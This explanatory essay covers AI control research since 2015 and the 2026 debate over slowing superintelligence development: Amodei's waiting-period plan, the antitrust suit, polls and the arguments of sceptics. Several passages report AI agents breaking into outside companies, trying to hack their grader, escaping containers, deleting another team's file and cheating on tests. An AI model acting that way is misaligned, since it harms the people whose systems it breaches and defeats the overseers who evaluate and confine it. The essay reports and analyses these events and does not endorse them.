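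AI models are changing quickly. At the rate that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the length of task that models can complete would have grown by more than 80% between the report's cut-off date and METR's review of it. METR (2026) judged a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Planning, persistence and skill with computers would help a model both to complete longer tasks and to cause a catastrophe, though a model that can do the first can't necessarily do the second.

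Nobody can be sure of noticing when a model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, partly because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety has to rest on the safeguards and the alignment training, and METR found that case much less convincing.

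## What research on control has been proposed as a precaution, and what came of it?

Since 2015, researchers have proposed work on proving how AI systems will behave, giving them the right aims, securing them, and keeping them open to correction. This work has produced useful training methods and much better tests, but nobody has a method that would reliably control a superintelligence. In 2026, many of the people building AI concluded that the research needs more time and began asking governments for ways to slow AI development.

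### Starting before anyone is certain

If people expected aliens to arrive in a few decades, as in the 2014 article in The Independent, they would start preparing at once because the preparations might also take decades. The case for preparing early for superintelligence has to allow for uncertainty about when it will arrive.

Suppose a reliable method of control takes 15 years to develop, and superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in 10 years, a 30% chance of arriving in 20, a 30% chance of arriving in 40 and a 20% chance of never arriving.

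| When the research starts | When it finishes | Chance that it finishes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 15 | 20% |
| In 10 years | Year 25 | 50% |
| Once arrival is clearly 5 years away | 10 years after arrival | 80% |

Waiting for certainty is the worst option, because the research takes longer than the time between the warning and the arrival of superintelligence. Starting now rather than in 10 years helps only if superintelligence arrives in 20 years. If it arrives in 10, the research will be too late either way, and if it arrives in 40, there is time to wait.

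*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) compared research on controlling AI to home insurance. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and the paper argued that a modest investment in this research is likewise justified as long as the chance of building very capable AI is "non-negligible".

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation develops visibly over generations, so Martian colonists could safely leave the problem until later. Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

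Ng and Russell mainly disagree about how much warning people would get. Ng would be right to wait if AI approached human level slowly and visibly. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem decades earlier than researchers had forecast in 2023, so people can't count on decades of warning.

Another weakness of the insurance comparison is that an insurer pays a known sum after a fire, while research on a machine that nobody has built may turn out to be useless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to explain why he saw little point in pausing AI development in 2023. He writes that the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

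This depends on what the researchers want to learn. Biologists learned a great deal about genes from bacteria, but nothing about psychology. Similarly, the off-switch game applies to any machine that is unsure what people want, whatever its design, but a method for inspecting one kind of program may be useless for another.

### The priorities of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, one of the four non-profits the 2014 article had praised, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it, including Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but also Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was exaggerating the dangers of AI.

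Russell and Tegmark, two of the authors of the 2014 article, wrote the accompanying research priorities with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They divided the technical work into four strands:

- Verification ("Did I build the system right?") means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity ("Did I build the right system?") means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted.
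- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?") means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running.

A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ". The proof is no help if φ is false in the real world or if ψ isn't what people want. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy this requirement perfectly by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Its designers should have specified a clean floor, but a proof could not have revealed this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check a specification against.

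Each strand had a long-term version for very capable systems. The problem for verification was a machine that rewrites itself. Gödel's theorem makes it hard to use one formal system to prove that another, equally powerful system is reliable. For validity, Russell and colleagues suggested machines that learn people's values by observing their behavior. They expected capable systems trained by reward to try to manipulate the reward. For security, they proposed "containers" for systems that might misbehave, and for control, work on corrigibility.

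Some critics of such research think it takes money and attention away from harms that AI already causes. This complaint doesn't fit the 2015 document well, since Russell and colleagues also called for research on unemployment, autonomous weapons, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. The two kinds of work also overlap. When an AI agent deletes another team's file to free up disk space, that is both a nuisance today and a small failure of control. But attention is harder to share than methods, since a minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on present harms.

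### Grants, a pledge and government institutes

The first funding for this research was modest. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, and that July the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams. The average grant was less than $200,000, roughly enough to employ one researcher for a year or two.

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point. That was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the pledge would be worth about a quarter of one percent of the total by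 the end of the four years:

20% / 3^4 ≈ 0.25%

The team lasted ten months. Its best-known work was the experiment in which weak models supervised stronger ones. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of that power. A voluntary pledge evidently offers little protection when the company that made it also needs the chips for products.

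Governments started institutes around the same time. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States followed with a similar body, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. These institutes mostly test models, which few people outside the companies did in 2015. The British institute found cheating in every model it examined. However, testers can find that a model misbehaves without learning how to fix it.

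The British institute, which has a budget of about £66 million per year, also funds research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that started with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, with money from OpenAI and others. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months.

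These sums are far larger than Musk's gift but tiny compared with spending on AI itself. At $40,000 per chip, $40 million would buy about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, while a one-gigawatt campus can hold several hundred thousand. AI companies also fund their own safety research, but they don't publish figures that would allow a fair comparison.

### From research to buying time

If the 15 years of research in the example had begun with the 2015 letter, they would end in 2030. By 2026, some forecasters expected superintelligence before then. Adding researchers might shorten the work somewhat, and the other way to finish in time is to delay building the machine.

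A company that slows down alone may fall behind. This makes slowing down a prisoner's dilemma, since all the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that even a collective slowdown would require a way for companies and countries to check that the others were keeping to it.

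In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of companies building advanced AI asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now runs a rival company.

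The signers wanted the option to slow down in case AI systems took over AI research and progress outran the precautions. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This applies the reasoning in the table to treaties and inspections. Methods for checking what goes on in another country's data centres may take years to develop, so they have to exist before anyone needs them.

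The letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman paused the company's model training after the incident and said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

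On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot about what goes wrong from current models, which they could not from those of 2023. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and finally that governments seek a worldwide agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other leading companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

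### Amodei's plan for legislation

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to test their models and publish safety frameworks.

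The most unusual proposal is a waiting period. A company that finished a much more capable model couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This is meant to interrupt the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion and give people time to study the new model before it influences its successor. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

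In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate how much the wait would delay AI progress. He generously assumed that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the median result, the wait postponed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay is small partly because a company could keep using its older models during the wait.

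These figures are very uncertain, but they are well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for, so the rest of that time would have to come from other measures. Lifland thinks even a year or two isn't enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international agreement.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Using a model, Lifland estimates the benefit of a 14-day wait at two to four weeks and of the postponement at two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost too inadequate for words.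 He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

Blocking dangerous training runs could gain time, but only if officials can recognise them. An agency would at first have much the same evidence that METR found inadequate when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

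### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with a single family of models can absorb. He thinks they would be unworkable for the many small custom models that other businesses build.

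He is right about fixed costs. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $10 million. But Amodei's proposals target frontier models, so whether they would burden small firms depends on which companies a law covered. Parts of the plan would also be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection. Amodei argues, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits.

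Other sceptics have questioned Anthropic's timing. Scientific American noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could well benefit from looking responsible, which is a reason to check its claims carefully. But a waiting period would delay self-improvement by the same amount whatever its proposer's motives.

The companies also face a legal obstacle. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law is partly meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back products, and a joint slowdown could look much the same from outside. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver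 for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Legislation would largely avoid this problem, because companies that each obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another, but so far there isn't any. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the companies' warnings in September were running into "political intransigence" in Washington. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

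That description fits Washington better than the rest of the industry. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's leaders warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, solving the validity problem of 2015 wouldn't be enough to keep such a system under human control.

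### Results against the requests of 2015

Russell and colleagues foresaw several of the failures of 2026 but predicted less well which remedies would work. They expected capable systems to try to manipulate their own reward signals, and that July OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that graded them. It is hard to say how much the 2015 letter contributed to the progress since then, because companies also had commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions.

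Verification has achieved the least for AI systems themselves. Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers would build agents out of separate modules, such as one for predictions and another for goals, and combine proofs about each. Developers instead built huge neural networks with no separate module for goals. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check, which should make ordinary software easier to verify, including the software that confines a model. But someone still has to state in mathematical terms what the model must never do.

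The work on validity produced the most widely used result. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. This took about 900 judgements, without anyone defining a backflip. Developers later used the same method to turn language models into helpful assistants. This also made the models much easier to sell and probably sped up the race. The method only works if people can tell good behaviour from bad, and a superintelligence may do things they can't judge.

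Security has improved from a low base. The containers that Russell and colleagues proposed are now routine, but agents still escaped from them in 2026, sometimes because of a simple configuration error. While its next model was delayed, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. Extra time can evidently help, though it is unsettling that so many problems remained.

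Researchers studying control in the narrow sense have produced precise definitions, theorems about when a machine would interfere with its off switch, and small agents that leave the switch alone in grid worlds. They have not shown that any method works on a highly capable system.

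## How have scientists, public figures and the public received these claims?

Most prominent critics have disputed how soon superintelligence will come or whether it would threaten anyone, but few have denied that it is possible. Since 2023, many leading AI researchers have called the danger serious, and polls suggest that most Americans agree. People who share this worry disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, slow its development or just test AI systems more carefully.

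### The first reactions, 2014–15

Much of the press treated the 2014 article as a warning from Hawking alone, and some reports reversed its point. io9, for example, ran the headline *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our ‘Worst Mistake In History’*, but the four scientists had used those words about dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction, not about building them.

In Salon, the journalist Andrew Leonard replied that self-driving cars and Siri owed more to cheap sensors and fast data processing than to any progress towards thinking machines. He thought real machine intelligence was hardly closer than 20 years earlier. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* reports his objections and answers by repeating that no physical law rules out such machines. Leonard and the magazine could both be right, because he was disputing that such machines were likely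 soon and it was defending only the claim that they were possible. Leonard also thought machines were "not yet scary" because they only did what people told them, but in Wiener's example a bottle factory bankrupts its owner by doing what it was told.

That December, the BBC asked Hawking about his new communication software, which used a simple form of AI. He answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because people evolve too slowly to compete with machines that redesign themselves. Elon Musk had already tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in November 2014 he said he expected something seriously dangerous to happen within ten years. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015 that superintelligence worried him too, but he thought it was decades away. All three accepted that such machines were possible, might be hard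 to control and deserved attention now, but they disagreed about whether the machines were likely to arrive soon.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. He saw nothing to prepare for because he didn't think such AI was likely soon.

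The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2015 that intelligence is the ability to solve problems, while the urge to dominate is a separate product of human evolution that alarmists were projecting onto machines. LeCun made a similar argument about drives, and he also thought human-level AI was far off. Both mainly disputed the claim that superintelligent machines would be hard to control. The usual reply is the theory of instrumental convergence.

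None of these sceptics based their case on a physical barrier to superintelligence. Brooks has long described people as machines, and LeCun has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. Tegmark later applied the 2014 article's point about physics directly to intelligence. He told The Guardian, in an interview quoted by MIT News, that intelligence is just information processing by moving particles and that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. The article had left a gap between computation and intelligence, which Tegmark filled by assuming, without argument, that intelligence is information processing.

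### What changed in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for the research behind modern neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate committee that human-level AI might arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away.

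Both men had changed their minds mainly about whether superintelligent machines were likely to arrive soon, after seeing what systems like ChatGPT could do. Their alarm carried unusual weight because they had helped to invent the technology, but LeCun, who knew it equally well, was not worried.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no date, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it if they agreed that the risk was large enough to matter and worth preparing for.

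### The call for a prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and until developing it had "strong public buy-in".

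The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signers included eight Nobel laureates, Hinton among them, as well as Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed too.

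The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed in 2023, did not sign this time, though some of their researchers did. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The statement sets no limit on how close to superintelligence a developer may come, which matters because researchers may have to study very capable systems to learn how to control a superintelligence. Signers accept that superintelligence would be hard to control and is worth preparing for, but someone who thinks it is a century away could also sign.

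### Politicians and the Pope

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and people who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

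The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matched a typical person would qualify. The magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons.

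Sanders accepts all four claims. He told the Associated Press that a machine smarter than people could act independently of human control. Several employees of AI companies endorsed his bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

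President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the technology's power. Roll Call reports that he told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If others adopt this usage, a politician who promises to win the race for superintelligence may be referring only to better chatbots.

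In Britain, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 lawmakers, including a former minister for AI, who support its campaign against extinction risk from AI. The group wants countries to prohibit superintelligence.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and he called for institutions, especially international ones, to apply ethical principles that are mostly known already. His advice supports preparing for more powerful AI, but governments could also apply it to the systems they use today, whether or not superintelligence is possible or near.

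### The sceptics of 2026

Newport comes closer than most sceptics to denying that superintelligent machines are possible. He says that nobody knows whether they can exist, and he thinks they are a long way off if they can. Yet he wants somebody to intervene at OpenAI and Anthropic, because he thinks their pursuit of superintelligence makes them reckless. He compares OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face break-in to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he supports some of the same restrictions as people who think superintelligence is likely soon.

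*Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, who calls the danger unproven theory. He still thinks engineers must test and monitor the technology, and sometimes restrict it if they aren't confident in their controls. Someone who fears superintelligence would ask for the same precautions, but would worry more about whether engineers can tell when their confidence is justified.

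Pinker is still a sceptic too. In 2023 he complained that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology and the history of technology (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). In September 2026 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward put-downs more than truth, and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

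He offered several arguments instead. One is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) quotes and answers this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He expects growth to level off eventually, but sees no reason why it would do so just below human level. He added that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

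The limits Pinker describes also apply to people, so a machine subject to them could still far exceed human abilities. Alexander's argument also has a gap, because models can keep improving without ever passing a particular level. His case depends on how large the improvements have been. In 2022 he predicted, correctly and against Pinker's view, that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at problems like adding one trophy to two.

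In November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI seems safe for years and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The two men may disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock judgement in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) finds that both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it.

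The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the usual claims about superintelligence each combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic who doubts only the speed still has reason to prepare, because the disagreement is about how much time there is to do so.

### How worried are researchers and the public?

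The largest surveys of researchers ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reported by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause this was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause it. The higher estimate for the narrower question suggests that most respondents had no settled number in mind.

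About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. These shares are too high if worried people were more likely to reply. But even if none of the others would have given such an answer, 6% to 8% of everyone contacted did. Still, about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

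The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), more than half put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

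Estimates from prominent individuals vary far more.

| Who | Estimated chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | Human extinction |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone |

The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high". Pinker, whom Robbins quotes, calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". He has a point, because nobody can calculate them from past cases. But a government has to act on some estimate, even if only implicitly, and treating the chance as zero needs as much justification as treating it as 10%.

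Many Americans are worried too. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. In another US poll in September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

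People who gave these answers accept that superintelligent machines are possible and hard to control, but their answers don't show when they expect the danger. "Somewhat likely" could mean a 10% chance to one person and 60% to another. In the same YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This is compatible with worrying about AI, since one person giving up a chatbot doesn't make humanity any safer.

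Opinion about policy depends more on the wording. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its 2025 statement, 64% of US adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. Only 5% supported the status quo, according to figures quoted under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post. But the status quo is described there as "fast, unregulated development", which few people would choose. Many would also agree that almost any product should be proven safe first, without considering the drawbacks of a ban.

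### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that says its product might take over the world is also saying that the product is very powerful. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, that such claims help AI companies justify enormous valuations and present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians. He objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable and calls the prophecy "a strategy for power", but he doesn't try to prove that superintelligence is impossible.

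O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with profit. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will act on their warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

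Alexander replies that AI company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the risk with other worried people in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The 2014 article is an even clearer case, since none of its four authors was running an AI company. Good and Wiener had raised the same concerns half a century earlier.

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Hinton is an imperfect example because he spent ten years at Google, but he left before warning the public. Others gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt,"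 he added, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He thought executives toned down their fears when they spoke to the press. Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

This evidence makes it hard to believe that companies invented the warnings, but it doesn't rule out that some companies exploit them. Alexander himself retells a story from The New Yorker in which an OpenAI adviser proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money.

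People who aren't worried have interests too. LeCun, for example, runs an AI company. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want to avoid regulation have promoted the idea that safety warnings are a ploy. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

The Center for AI Safety made a narrower version of the charge on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

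The signers include Tegmark, Pinker, Yampolskiy and Nate Soares, who helped to define corrigibility, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the signers disagree on almost everything except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

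They could all sign because the main accusation is inconsistency. If self-improving AI could escape control, Anthropic shouldn't be racing to build it, and if it couldn't, Anthropic is misleading people. Anthropic usually replies that someone will build such systems anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. That defence is consistent, but it holds only if the careful developer behaves differently from the others, and that February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

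### Do they distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan also argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm tracks. He points out that governments have set up institutes for extreme risks while labour protections lag behind. Korman (2026) makes a similar complaint about security in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, Korman argued that the real danger is mundane and that AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse.

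Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, as the charge implies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

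That is good evidence about public opinion, at least in the short term, but it doesn't show how ministers spend their time or foundations spend their money, which is closer to O'Sullivan's complaint. His examples from government are mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied its strictest reporting duties to the largest models, but Trump had revoked it almost a year before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms.

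Korman's example can also support the opposite conclusion, because the break-in was not only a present-day security problem but also a small failure of control, like the deletion of another team's file.
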